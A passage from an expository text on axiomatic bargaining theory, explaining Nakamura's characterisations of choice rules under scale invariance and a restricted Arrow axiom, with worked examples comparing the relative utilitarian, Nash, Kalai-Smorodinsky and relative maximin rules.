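The ordering is the same for every feasible set, but the vector that represents a settlement depends on the set's maxima. In A, (6, 6) becomes (1/2, 3/4), while in B it becomes (1, 3/4).

Nakamura's first theorem concerns orderings with three properties:

- *Weakly monotone*: a vector is strictly better if it gives everybody more, and at least as good if it gives nobody less.
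- *Symmetric*: swapping people's utilities gives an equally good vector.
- *Homogeneous*: multiplying every entry of two vectors by the same positive number does not change how they rank.

**Theorem 1.** A choice rule satisfies intermediate efficiency, scale invariance, anonymity and Arrow's axiom for sets with equal individual maxima if and only if a weakly monotone, symmetric and homogeneous ordering rationalises it after normalisation.

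Intermediate efficiency means that all selected vectors are weakly efficient and at least one is strongly efficient.

**Theorem 2.** A rule satisfies continuity and the four conditions in Theorem 1 if and only if it selects the vectors x in S that maximise W(x/m(S)) for some continuous, weakly monotone, symmetric and homogeneous function W.

For a function, homogeneous means that multiplying every entry by α multiplies the value by α.

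Maximising such an ordering is enough to satisfy the restricted axiom. Suppose everybody's maximum is 5 in the larger set and 4 in the smaller one. Normalising divides every utility by 5 in the larger set and by 4 in the smaller one. A homogeneous ordering ranks the vectors the same way in both cases, so the best vectors in the larger set are still best in the smaller one if they belong to it.

### How the proof works

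The other direction of Theorem 1 requires us to build an ordering from the rule's selections. We can no longer compare x and y by what the rule selects from their comprehensive hull H(x, y), because the two people may have different maxima in it. Nakamura adds all the vectors that we can make from x and y by swapping people's utilities. Write P(x, y) for the comprehensive hull of all of these. Everybody has the same maximum in this set, namely the largest number in either vector. We can therefore define:

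x ≽ y if the rule selects x from P(x, y).

The only strongly efficient vectors in P(x, y) are x, y and the vectors we get from them by swaps. The rule must select at least one of these, and by anonymity it then selects x or y itself. So the ranking is complete.

For the same reason, the rule selects x, y or z from the corresponding hull for three vectors, P(x, y, z). The rest of the proof that the ranking is transitive is the same as for ordinary hulls. Every set in the proof now has equal maxima, so we don't need Arrow's full axiom.

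The three properties follow quickly. If x gives everybody more than y, then y is not weakly efficient in P(x, y), so x is strictly better. If x gives nobody less than y, then P(x, y) lies within the hull of x and its swaps, and the rule selects x by intermediate efficiency and anonymity. Anonymity also makes the swaps of a vector equally good. Multiplying everybody's utilities by the same number turns P(x, y) into the corresponding set for the rescaled vectors, so scale invariance makes the ordering homogeneous.

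We still have to show that the rule selects the vectors the ordering ranks highest in any set S with equal maxima, even if S is not symmetric. Let T consist of the vectors in S and every vector we can make by swapping their entries. T is symmetric and has the same maxima as S. By anonymity, at least one vector that the rule selects from T is in S, so the restricted axiom gives F(S) = F(T) ∩ S.

Let x be any vector the rule selects from S, and let y be any vector in S. The rule also selects x from T, and P(x, y) lies inside T, so by the restricted axiom the rule selects x from P(x, y). Every selected vector is therefore at least as good as everything in S. Conversely, suppose x is at least as good as everything in S, and let z be a vector the rule selects from S. The rule selects x from P(x, z) because x ≽ z. It also selects z from T, so the restricted axiom requires it to select x from T,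 and therefore from S.

Scale invariance extends the result to sets with unequal maxima. We divide each person's utilities by that person's maximum, find the best vectors in the rescaled set, and multiply by the same maxima to return to the original units. Without scale invariance, the restricted axiom would not constrain the choice from these sets, so a rule could maximise the product of utilities when the maxima are equal and the sum when they are not.

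### Applying the construction to A and B

To avoid fractions, we can scale each person's maximum to 24. In A, we multiply person 1's utilities by 2 and person 2's by 3. In B, where person 1's maximum is 6, we multiply person 1's utilities by 4 and person 2's by 3.

| Original vector | In A, rescaled | In B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) | (8, 24) | (16, 24) |
| (6, 6) | (12, 18) | (24, 18) |
| (12, 1) | (24, 3) | not feasible |

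Suppose the arbitrator uses the relative utilitarian rule. From P((8, 24), (12, 18)), they select (8, 24) and its mirror image (24, 8), which have the highest sum, 32. From P((16, 24), (24, 18)), they select (24, 18) and (18, 24), which sum to 42. The ordering therefore ranks (8, 24) above (12, 18) and (24, 18) above (16, 24). It also ranks (24, 3) below (8, 24). Converting the best vectors back to the original units gives (4, 8) for A and (6, 6) for B, as it should.

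The two selections were inconsistent as choices between (4, 8) and (6, 6), but they do not conflict after normalisation, because they are then choices from two different pairs of vectors.

Comparing x and y in H(x, y) would not have revealed this ordering, because with two people every rule covered by Theorem 1 makes the same selection as the Nash rule from the hull of two positive vectors. Suppose x gives person 1 more and y gives person 2 more. Their normalised versions are (1, x₂/y₂) and (y₁/x₁, 1). Swapping the entries of the second gives (1, y₁/x₁), which is equally good by symmetry. So x is at least as good as y whenever x₂/y₂ ≥ y₁/x₁, that is, whenever x₁x₂ ≥ y₁y₂. The symmetric set P(x, y) is more informative because both people already have the same maximum in it, so normalisation does not favour either of them.

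### From the ordering to a function

To prove Theorem 2, we look for a number g such that E(g), the distribution that gives everybody g, is as good as x. We do this as we would for ordinary welfare functions, except that we compare x and E(g) in P(x, E(g)) instead of their ordinary hull. By continuity, the rule selects both vectors for some g, and we set W(x) = g. If we double g and every entry of x, the two vectors remain tied by scale invariance. So W(2x) = 2W(x), and the same argument works for any positive multiple.

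Theorem 1 covers Xu and Yoshihara's equitable Nash rule, but Theorem 2 does not. The rule breaks ties in the product in favour of the largest minimum normalised utility. It violates Arrow's full axiom, but after normalisation, an ordering by product and then by smallest entry rationalises it. This ordering has the three properties in Theorem 1. The rule is not continuous. It selects only (6, 6) from the hull of (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), but if we raise the 12 even slightly, it selects the first corner instead.

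Xu and Yoshihara use the same-maxima version of Arrow's axiom to explain this choice of (6, 6). Multiplying person 1's utilities by 4 and person 2's by 3 gives (12, 36), (24, 18) and (36, 12). Adding (18, 24) makes the set symmetric and leaves both maxima at 36. All four corners have the same product. Xu and Yoshihara's *equity principle* rules out the two extreme ones because the entries of (24, 18) lie strictly between 12 and 36. By anonymity, the rule selects both (24, 18) and (18, 24). Removing (18, 24) does not change the maxima, so by Arrow's axiom the rule must select only (24, 18), which is (6, 6) in the original units.

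Nakamura also reports a result for continuous rules from a companion paper, *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*. We can represent every rule in Theorem 2 using products of normalised utilities, even if the rule violates Nash's condition. Nakamura takes this to mean that evaluating outcomes by products does not stem from Nash's condition alone.

### Why the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is an exception

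Nakamura gives examples of rules that each violate just one of the conditions. Maximin without normalisation violates only scale invariance, and maximising person 1's utility violates only anonymity. Selecting every weakly efficient vector violates only the restricted axiom. Leximin applied to normalised utilities satisfies everything in Theorem 1 but is not continuous.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies every condition in both theorems except intermediate efficiency. From A it selects only (6, 4), although (6, 6) gives person 2 more and person 1 the same. After normalisation, we can still rationalise the rule with an ordering that ranks vectors by their smallest entry and breaks ties in favour of the vector with less total excess over that entry. But this ordering isn't weakly monotone, because it ranks (1/2, 1/2) above (1/2, 3/4).

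Nakamura also shows that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the only rule that satisfies scale invariance, the restricted axiom, weak efficiency and *strong symmetry*, which requires equal utilities whenever the feasible set is symmetric. This result weakens intermediate efficiency to weak efficiency and replaces anonymity with strong symmetry.

The proof, which adapts one by Xu and Yoshihara, is easy to follow on A. In units that make both maxima 24, the corners are (8, 24), (12, 18) and (24, 3), and the highest feasible vector with equal entries is (12, 12). No feasible vector gives both people more than 12, so the set lies inside the hull of (12, 24) and (24, 12). This larger set is symmetric and also has maxima of 24. Strong symmetry and weak efficiency require the rule to select (12, 12) from it, and the restricted axiom then requires the same choice from rescaled A. This vector is (6, 4)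 in the original units.

### Equal maxima and unchanged maxima

Theorem 1 would be false if we replaced Nakamura's restricted axiom with the same-maxima condition of Roth and of Xu and Yoshihara. The weaker condition still gives us an ordering of normalised utilities. Scale invariance lets us consider only sets in which everybody's maximum is 1. The union of two such sets is another, so Hansson's theorem applies, and a rule that satisfies Arrow's axiom on these sets has a rationalising ordering. This argument doesn't need efficiency or anonymity, but it doesn't show that the ordering is homogeneous.

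Take the rule for two people that maximises

W(z) = z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂/2,

where z₁ and z₂ are normalised utilities. It is strongly efficient, anonymous, scale invariant and continuous. It also satisfies the same-maxima condition, because the score of a vector does not change if the maxima stay the same.

Let S be the comprehensive hull of (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2.4, 2.4), and let T be the hull of the same vectors together with (5, 0) and (0, 5). Each person's maximum is 4 in S and 5 in T.

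| Vector | Normalised in S | Score in S | Normalised in T | Score in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) or (1, 4) | (1, 0.25) or (0.25, 1) | 1.375 | (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8) | 1.08 |
| (2.4, 2.4) | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.38 | (0.48, 0.48) | 1.0752 |
| (5, 0) or (0, 5) | not feasible | – | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 |

The rule violates Nakamura's axiom. It selects (4, 1) and (1, 4) from T, and both are feasible in S, so the axiom requires it to select exactly these two vectors from S, but it selects (2.4, 2.4) instead.

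The reversal happens because moving from S to T multiplies every normalised utility by 0.8, and so multiplies the sum z₁ + z₂ by 0.8 but the product z₁z₂ by 0.64. The product favours balanced vectors, so the rule gives balance less weight when the maxima are higher. The same-maxima condition allows this, even though (5, 0) and (0, 5) raise both people's maxima by the same proportion and the rule selects neither of them. Someone who accepts Dubra's argument that equal proportional changes preserve relative bargaining power should reject the rule and prefer Nakamura's condition.

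### Why the restricted axiom leaves so many rules

Under Arrow's full axiom, scale invariance means that rescaling each person's utilities separately does not change the ordering, because rescaling H(x, y) gives the hull of the rescaled vectors. With strong efficiency and continuity, the only possible orderings are those given by weighted products of utilities.

Under the restricted axiom, we compare x and y in P(x, y). Rescaling each person's utilities separately does not generally turn this set into the one we need for the rescaled pair. For example, P((8, 24), (12, 18)) has corners (8, 24), (12, 18), (18, 12) and (24, 8). Doubling person 1's utilities changes these to (16, 24), (24, 18), (36, 12) and (48, 8). But to compare (16, 24) with (24, 18), we need the set whose other corners are (18, 24) and (24, 16). Scale invariance therefore does not connect the two comparisons, and the relative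 utilitarian rule can rank (8, 24) above (12, 18) and (24, 18) above (16, 24). Only a *common* factor turns P(x, y) into the set for the rescaled pair, so we get only homogeneity.

With two people, we can describe exactly how much freedom this leaves in Theorem 2. Let f(t) = W(t, 1) for t between 0 and 1. Giving both people the share f(t) of their maxima is exactly as good for the group as giving one person the share t and the other their full maximum. By symmetry and homogeneity, f determines W for every other vector. Weak monotonicity adds only that f(t) never falls as t rises and that f(t)/t never rises. Any continuous f with these properties and f(1) = 1 gives a rule that satisfies all five conditions.

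If one person gets a quarter of their maximum and the other gets all of theirs, the equivalent equal share can therefore be anything from 1/4 to 1. If we also require strong efficiency and Arrow's full axiom, the share must be 1/2, because only the Nash rule remains, for which f(t) = √t.

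## Choosing a welfare function for normalised utilities

Under Nakamura's general theorem, an arbitrator can still choose among many welfare functions for normalised utilities. To narrow them down, we have to decide how one person's gain should count against another's loss. Nakamura does this by adding conditions that apply only to feasible sets in which everybody has the same individual maximum. Scale invariance then determines the choice from all other sets.

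### Putting the worse-off person first

*Hammond equity*, named after the economist Peter Hammond, covers conflicts between two people that leave everyone else unaffected. Suppose that moving from x to y helps the worse-off person and hurts the better-off one, who remains the better off of the two. If y is feasible and the rule selects x, it must also select y. The sizes of the gain and the loss don't matter, so for normalised utilities, (0.26, 0.27) must be at least as good as (0.25, 1), even though person 1 gains only 0.01 and person 2 loses 0.73.

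Nakamura proves that if we add Hammond equity to the conditions for a continuous welfare function, only the relative maximin rule remains. For two people, if a is less than b, Hammond equity implies that the vector (a + ε, a + 2ε) is at least as good as (a, b) for every small positive ε. As ε shrinks to zero, continuity makes (a, a) at least as good as (a, b). But (a, a) gives nobody more than (a, b) does, so it can't be better. The two are therefore tied, and the value of a vector is its smallest entry. For larger groups, we pair the worst-off person with each of the others in turn.

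The proof needs continuity. Leximin applied to normalised utilities also satisfies Hammond equity, but it ranks (a, b) above (a, a).

### Ignoring people who are not affected

Utilitarians reject Hammond equity because it ignores how much people gain and lose. Two other conditions lead to the relative utilitarian rule:

- *Equal additions*: if everybody's utility rises by the same amount in every feasible vector, it rises by that amount in the selected vectors too.
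- *Separability*: people who have the same utility in two vectors do not affect how those vectors rank.

The Nash rule violates the first. From the comprehensive hull of (1, 9), (4, 4) and (9, 1), it selects (4, 4), whose product is 16. If everybody gets 4 more, the corners become (5, 13), (8, 8) and (13, 5), with products of 65, 64 and 65, and the rule selects (5, 13) and (13, 5) instead. Someone who thinks inequality matters less when everybody is well off may regard this as a merit.

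Nakamura shows that, for three or more people, only the relative utilitarian rule satisfies both these two conditions and those for a continuous welfare function. His proof uses an earlier theorem about social welfare orderings, but a chain of trade-offs illustrates the main idea.

When only two people's utilities change, separability means that the others don't matter. Equal additions and homogeneity then imply that the rate at which we can trade utility between the two people depends only on which of them is worse off. Suppose the better-off person must gain r units to make up for each unit that the worse-off person loses. Among three people with different utilities, a gain of r units for the middle person makes up for a loss of one unit for the lowest. If the middle person then loses those r units, a gain of r² units for the highest makes up for that. But comparing the lowest and highest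 people directly gives r, so r² = r and r must be 1. Separability also excludes rules that ignore one of the two people's gains, as maximin does. Under maximin, raising one person from 1 to 2 is an improvement if the others have 3, but not if one of them has 0.

When a rule weights people unequally by their position, the ranking of two options can depend on the utility of someone who is equally well off under both. For example, a rule might give the worst-off of three people a weight of 3, the middle person 2 and the best-off 1. If person 3 has 0, then (4, 15, 0) scores 23 and (8, 8, 0) scores 24. If person 3 has 20, the scores become 62 and 60. The ranking reverses because raising person 3's utility changes the other two people's positions, and so the ratio of their weights.

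With two people, there is no third person to create such a conflict. Separability then says little more than that it is always better for one person to have more when the other's utility stays the same. Nakamura's counterexample is a rule that maximises

α₁ × (smaller normalised utility) + α₂ × (larger normalised utility),

where α₁ and α₂ are positive and different. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the corners (4, 8), (6, 6) and (12, 1) of A score about 0.56, 0.58 and 0.42. The rule selects (6, 6), while the relative utilitarian rule selects (4, 8).

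### Relative fair rules and aversion to inequality

Between the relative utilitarian and relative maximin rules lies a family that Nakamura calls the *relative fair* rules. Each has a set W of possible weights for the n people. The weights in each list are non-negative and sum to one, and W is closed, convex and symmetric, so swapping the weights in any of its lists gives another list in W. The rule selects the vectors x in S that maximise

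min over w in W of [w₁x₁/m₁(S) + … + wₙxₙ/mₙ(S)].

The arbitrator evaluates each vector using the weights in W that give it the lowest score. If W contains only the list of equal weights, this is the relative utilitarian rule. If W contains every possible list of weights, the lowest score comes from putting all the weight on the person with the lowest normalised utility, which gives relative maximin.

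Nakamura adds equal additions and his compromise condition to the conditions for a continuous welfare function. Under the compromise condition, a rule may reject a feasible mixture of selected vectors only if it selects a vector that is at least as good for everybody.

The proof first uses equal additions to extend the welfare function to vectors with negative entries. The vectors at least as good as zero then form a set that is convex, by compromise, and contains every positive multiple of its members, by homogeneity. This set therefore consists of the vectors on one side of each of a family of flat surfaces through zero, and each surface corresponds to a list of weights in W. Giving everybody g is no better than x exactly when subtracting g from every entry of x leaves a vector in the set, which means that the weighted sum of x is at least g for every list in W. The value of x is the largest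 such g, which is the smallest weighted sum.

With two people, W is a range of weights for person 1, from some number k to 1 − k. The score is lowest when the worse-off person has weight 1 − k and the better-off person has weight k. The table shows how the choice from A changes as the range widens.

| Range of weights for person 1 | Score of (4, 8) | Score of (6, 6) | Selection from A |
|---|---|---|---|
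| 1/2 only | 0.667 | 0.625 | (4, 8) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 | (4, 8) and (6, 6) |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.556 | 0.583 | (6, 6) |
| 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | (6, t) for t from 4 to 6 |

A wider range of weights lowers the score of unequal vectors but doesn't change the score of equal ones. A vector is unequal here if people get different shares of their individual maxima. In the first row, the rule gives person 1 only a third of their maximum so that person 2 can get all of theirs. If no weight in W is zero, a gain for any person raises the score, so the rule is strongly efficient.

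With more people, sets of weights also differ in shape. One rule maximises a mixture of the average normalised utility and the smallest one, so it ranks (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.65, 0.65) equally. Another lets W contain every reordering of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and all their mixtures, so the weights are in the ratio 3:2:1 from worst-off to best-off. This rule ranks the second vector higher because it also takes account of inequality between the two better-off people.

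Nakamura also considers subtracting θ times the standard deviation from the average, with θ between 0 and 1. Any such θ works for two people, but for n people θ can be at most 1/√(n − 1). For example, with three people, (0.1, 0.1, 1) has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.42. If θ = 1, its score is negative, so the function ranks it below (0, 0, 0), which is worse for everybody.

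### Why relative maximin and Kalai-Smorodinsky differ

The relative maximin rule selects from A every point (6, t) with t from 4 to 6, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects only (6, 4). Person 2 therefore gets up to two units less under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and nobody gets more.

Relative maximin always includes a strongly efficient vector, in this case (6, 6). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies strong symmetry, which means it selects only vectors with equal utilities from symmetric sets. No rule can do both, because in the comprehensive hull of (4, 8) and (8, 4) the highest vector with equal utilities is (4, 4), which is not strongly efficient. Strong symmetry and weak efficiency together require a rule to select only (4, 4) from this set, while relative maximin also selects (4, 8), (8, 4) and every vector on the segments joining them to (4, 4).

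For two people, Nakamura shows that if we require only weak efficiency and keep the other conditions for the relative fair rules, the rules that qualify are exactly the relative fair rules and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The following example shows why there are no intermediate rules.

1. Suppose a rule selects (4, 6) from the hull of (4, 8) and (8, 4).
2. If we double all the utilities, scale invariance requires it to select (8, 12) from the hull of (8, 16) and (16, 8).
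3. If we then take 4 from everybody, equal additions require it to select (4, 8) from the hull of (4, 12) and (12, 4).
4. This last set contains the original one, and each set has equal maxima. By the restricted version of Arrow's axiom, the rule must therefore select (4, 8) from the original set too.

So if the rule selects any point better than (4, 4) for person 2, it also selects the strongly efficient corner. Otherwise, it selects only (4, 4), and the same rescaling and shifting extend this choice to every other symmetric hull of this kind.

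Nakamura's proof doesn't work for three or more people, and he leaves open whether the theorem still holds. The difficulty is that rescaling and shifting can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order, but with three numbers they preserve the ratio of the gaps, so they can't, for example, turn (1, 2, 2) into (1, 2, 3).

The theorem does not hold in the same form for three people. Consider a rule that finds the vectors with the largest minimum normalised utility, then keeps those in which the other two people have equal normalised utilities. From the hull of (1, 2, 3) and its reorderings, it selects (1, t, t) for every t from 1 to 2, and all reorderings of these vectors. It isn't a relative fair rule, because it never selects (1, 2, 3), and it isn't the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which selects only (1, 1, 1).

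This rule satisfies all the conditions of the two-person theorem, though compromise is the least obvious. If the same person is worst off in two selected vectors, the other two people are still equal in any mixture. If different people are worst off, a mixture would have a higher minimum than either vector, so it can't be feasible. The same construction works for larger groups if everybody except one worst-off person must be equal. We still don't know exactly which rules the weaker conditions allow.

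### Expected utility within each feasible set

Peitler defends the relative utilitarian rule by a different standard of rationality. On this view, a rational arbitrator follows the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based on a set of axioms, and evaluates a lottery by the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The arbitrator's ranking may differ between feasible sets, so the relative utilitarian rule's inconsistency between A and B does not count against it.

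Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give reasons to let a ranking depend on the options available. One is Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. Peitler and Schlag start from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that a group whose preferences satisfy expected utility and respect unanimous preferences maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights.

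Peitler and Schlag allow a ranking to change when an option disappears, unless each person regards that option as equal to some lottery over the remaining ones. Together with anonymity and other conditions, this implies that welfare is the sum of people's utilities, with each person's utility scaled from 0 for their worst available option to 1 for their best. In bargaining, 0 is the utility of disagreement.

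Peitler proposes two conditions for choice rules. The convex hull of S, written conv S, is the set that becomes feasible when people can use any lottery over the vectors in S.

- *No benefit of randomisation*: F(S) ⊆ F(conv S). Vectors that the rule selects without lotteries remain selected when lotteries become available.
- *Convexity*: if S is convex and the rule selects two vectors from it, the rule also selects every mixture of them.

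The first condition holds because a lottery can't be better than its best outcome. The second holds because a lottery over two equally good outcomes is as good as either.

Peitler proves that the relative utilitarian rule is the only rule that satisfies these two conditions together with strong efficiency, scale invariance, anonymity and Arrow's axiom for sets with the same individual maxima. The result holds for two people as well as for larger groups, and feasible sets can be finite. On A, the proof goes as follows:

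1. After normalisation, the largest sum of utilities in A is 4/3, at (1/3, 1).
2. Consider the finite set consisting of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1/3) and (1/3, 1). By efficiency and anonymity, the rule selects the last two vectors and no others.
3. When lotteries become available, it still selects these two. By convexity it also selects all the mixtures of them, and by efficiency nothing else. So it selects every vector with a sum of 4/3.
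4. The new set contains normalised A and has the same maxima. By the restricted axiom, the rule selects from A exactly the vectors with a sum of 4/3. In the original units, the only one is (4, 8).

The Nash rule violates the first condition on A. It selects (6, 6) when lotteries are excluded, but about (6.57, 5.75) when they are allowed. The second point comes from a lottery that gives (4, 8) with probability about 0.68 and (12, 1) otherwise. The rule therefore ranks this lottery above (6, 6), even though it ranks both (4, 8) and (12, 1) below (6, 6).

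The Nash rule therefore meets Arrow's standard but not Peitler's, while the relative utilitarian rule does the opposite. A rule can meet both if we give up scale invariance. Peitler shows that the other conditions, combined with Arrow's full axiom, then lead to the ordinary utilitarian rule.

The two randomisation conditions are weaker than expected utility, so they don't always lead to a weighted sum. Without anonymity, they allow a rule that breaks every relative utilitarian tie in favour of person 1. They also allow a welfare function whose contours are straight lines with different slopes. Peitler has to add a continuity condition and a version of the independence axiom of expected utility to obtain the weighted relative utilitarian rules.

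### Is an equal chance worth anything?

The main objection to Peitler's standard concerns cases where only a lottery can treat people equally. When two people want one indivisible object and lotteries are available, the Nash rule selects only the fair coin toss, (1/2, 1/2), so the arbitrator strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving either person the object directly. This preference is inconsistent with expected utility maximisation, under which the value of the toss is the average of the values of the two direct awards and so can't exceed both.

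The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a coin toss can still be better, because it gives both people a chance. For those who agree, the example is a reason to reject expected utility for group decisions rather than the Nash rule.

Peitler replies that the coin toss is attractive for reasons that do not conflict with expected utility. People may care about the procedure and mind losing a public toss less than being passed over. If so, the toss produces better outcomes, and their utilities should reflect this. A toss is also a sensible way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To exclude all these reasons, we should imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, for people who care only about who gets the object.

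Peitler then considers a randomising device that destroys the object with probability c and otherwise gives each person an equal chance of receiving it. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both rank the device above a direct award for any c below 1, even if the risk of destroying the object is 99 per cent and each person has only a 0.5 per cent chance of receiving it. The relative utilitarian rule ranks the direct award higher whenever c is above 0.

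This is a serious problem for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, but it doesn't show that an equal chance has no value. The two-person relative fair rules allow for intermediate views, so someone who shares Diamond's view doesn't have to give up nearly everything for an equal chance. If the weights for person 1 range from k to 1 − k, a direct award scores k and the device scores (1 − c)/2. The rule therefore ranks the device higher when c is less than 1 − 2k, which is the width of the range of weights. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the arbitrator would accept any risk below 20 per cent. Peitler would still call this irrational, since the arbitrator strictly prefers a toss with no risk to either award.

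Peitler also understands fairness as giving equal consideration to each person, which need not mean equal expected results. He cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence for his view because one party usually has the better legal case, whereas the argument about the coin concerns people with equal claims.

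The relative utilitarian rule has its own problem, which Steinerberger (2026) illustrates in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* with the convex hull of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, ε). All efficient divisions are tied if ε is zero, but the rule selects only (1, ε) if ε is even slightly positive. With ε = 0.01, person 1 gets their maximum and person 2 gets one per cent of theirs, while the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give each person about half of their maximum.

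Steinerberger measures the distance between two rules as the greatest distance between their selections from normalised convex problems for two people. The relative utilitarian rule is about 0.71 from both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, which are about 0.37 from each other. This distance doesn't establish which rule is right, but the example shows that a negligible advantage can make a large difference to the selection. Even a little aversion to inequality avoids this. A relative fair rule with weights from 0.45 to 0.55 gives both people about half when ε is 0.01.

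### Products with changing weights

Nakamura's companion paper writes every continuous rule in his general theorem, including the relative utilitarian rule, as one that maximises a function of the form

W(z) = max over c in C, min over w, of c(w) × z₁^w₁ × … × zₙ^wₙ,

where z is the vector of normalised utilities and w is a list of non-negative weights that sum to one. C is a symmetric collection of functions c that attach a positive or infinite factor to each list, and the logarithm of each c is convex where it is finite.

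Nakamura interprets C as a panel of experts. For each list of weights w, each expert multiplies the weighted product of utilities by a factor c(w), which is smaller for weights that the expert considers more reasonable. Each expert reports their lowest result, and an optimistic arbitrator uses the highest report.

For the Nash rule, one expert is enough. The factor is 1 for equal weights and infinite for every other list of weights, so the expert always uses equal weights. If the factor is 1 for every list, the product is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest normalised utility, which gives relative maximin.

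The proof takes logarithms of the normalised utilities, so that multiplying everybody's utility by the same number adds the same constant to everybody's logarithm. This lets Nakamura apply a theorem from the theory of decisions under uncertainty, which represents functions with this property using a maximum and a minimum of weighted sums. Reversing the logarithms turns the sums into products.

The relative utilitarian rule shows how little such a product may have in common with Nash's. For two people, we can write the average normalised utility as

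(z₁ + z₂)/2 = max over w of [z₁^w × z₂^(1 − w)] / [2 × w^w × (1 − w)^(1 − w)].

Here each expert uses only one list of weights, and the arbitrator chooses the expert with the highest report. The report is highest when each person's weight equals their share of the total normalised utility. In A, person 1's weight is therefore 1/4 at (4, 8) and 2/5 at (6, 6).

Normalising can't change the order of the products under the Nash rule, because it multiplies the product at every vector by the same factor. It can change the order of relative utilitarian scores, because the proportional change in the score depends on the vector. If we shrink A to B, person 1's normalised utilities double. The Nash product then doubles at both (4, 8) and (6, 6), so their order stays the same. The relative utilitarian score rises by 25 per cent at (4, 8) and by 40 per cent at (6, 6), so (6, 6) moves ahead.

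The representation is so flexible that we can infer little from it about the values behind a rule. Nakamura also shows that replacing scale invariance with invariance to a common change of units, and the restricted axiom with Arrow's full axiom, gives the same kind of formula without normalisation. The resulting family of rules includes the ordinary utilitarian rule.

Two further conditions bring the family closer to Nash's solution. Nakamura introduces them for an arbitrator who chooses technologies that multiply each person's goods by a fixed number in every period. *Independence of timing* requires the arbitrator to make the same choice whether they look at people's goods after one period or several. The relative utilitarian rule violates this condition. Suppose each person starts with one unit, and the available multipliers are (2, 10), (10, 2) and (6.5, 6.5). After one period, the equal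 option has the largest total, 13. After two periods, it gives each person 42.25 units, a total of 84.5, while (2, 10) gives them (4, 100), a total of 104.

The other condition, *combination improvement*, applies when the rule selects two technologies and everybody has the same maximum. From all two-period combinations, the rule must then select a result that is at least as good for everybody as using one technology in the first period and the other in the second. If the arbitrator selects both (2, 10) and (10, 2), for instance, using one after the other gives (20, 20). With both conditions, the rule maximises the smallest weighted product of normalised utilities over a fixed set of weights. These rules range from Nash, which uses only equal weights, to relative maximin, which uses all possible weights.

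## Rules that no single ordering explains

A rule that violates Arrow's choice axiom does not maximise any ordering of utility vectors, but it may still follow a principle. For example, the arbitrator may be unable to compare some settlements, or may use one criterion to draw up a shortlist and another to choose from it.

### Selecting two vectors that are not equally good

Suppose an arbitrator selects a and b because neither seems better than the other. Then a third option, c, becomes available, which is better than a but neither better nor worse than b. Nakada and Nakamura argue that the arbitrator should now select b and c and drop a. The expansion half of Arrow's axiom forbids this, because if b is still selected, a must be too.

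In their main example, an equal outcome E gives everyone modest utility, while an unequal outcome U has a higher total that is hard to redistribute because of political obstacles. Suppose E is (4, 4), U is (2, 12), and the arbitrator selects both. If (5, 5) then becomes feasible, an efficient rule must drop E, because (5, 5) is better for both people. Arrow's axiom then requires the rule to drop U as well, since E and U were both selected before and keeping U would mean keeping E. Adding one unit for each person to the equal outcome therefore settles the whole conflict between equality and total utility.

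If E and U had been exactly equally good, this would be the right result, because anything better than E would also be better than U. We can therefore tell a true tie from a failure to compare by slightly improving one option. If the arbitrator still selects the other, the two were not tied.

Most critics of Arrow's axiom attack the contraction half, which Nakada and Nakamura keep. They replace the expansion half with two weaker conditions:

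- *Weak expansion*: if the rule selects x from S and also from T, it selects x from S ∪ T.
- *Independence of irrelevant expansions*: if S ⊆ T and everything the rule selects from T is already in S, then the rule selects from T everything it selects from S.

The contraction half and weak expansion together are equivalent to a single equation, the *weak Arrow axiom*:

F(S) ∩ F(T) = F(S ∪ T) ∩ S ∩ T.

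The arbitrator can drop a without violating either new condition. Independence of irrelevant expansions does not apply, because the arbitrator selects the new option c. Weak expansion does not apply either, because the arbitrator would never select a from a set containing c.

In *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, Tyson (2005) reviews the same conditions for a decision-maker who may face any menu of options. The contraction half and weak expansion both hold exactly when there is a relation without cycles, "beats", such that the decision-maker always selects the options that no other available option beats. This relation need not be transitive. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and neither a nor c beats the other. The decision-maker then selects only a from all three, but selects both a and c when b is unavailable. Independence of irrelevant expansions rules this out, because adding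 b, which is not selected, should not eliminate c.

For a single-valued rule, independence of irrelevant expansions is the same as Nash's condition. So appealing to incomparable options doesn't help explain the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which fails that condition when we shrink A to B.

### From the two conditions to a ranking

Say that y *beats* x if the rule selects y but not x from the comprehensive hull H(x, y). Nakada and Nakamura assume that the rule is continuous and meets their weaker form of efficiency, so that if it selects a vector, it also selects every feasible vector that gives nobody less. They prove that such a rule satisfies the weak Arrow axiom and independence of irrelevant expansions if and only if

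F(S) = {x in S : no y in S beats x}

for some continuous relation in which beating is transitive and a vector that gives everybody more always beats the other. To derive the relation from the conditions, we can argue as follows:

1. *Beating is transitive.* Suppose x beats y and y beats z. The rule cannot select y from H(x, y, z), because the contraction half would then make it select y from H(x, y). It cannot select z for the same reason. By efficiency, it selects x, and everything else it selects gives nobody more than x does. All these vectors are in H(x, z). If the rule selected z from H(x, z), independence of irrelevant expansions would make it select z from H(x, y, z) too, which it does not. By the contraction half it does select x from H(x, z), so x beats z.
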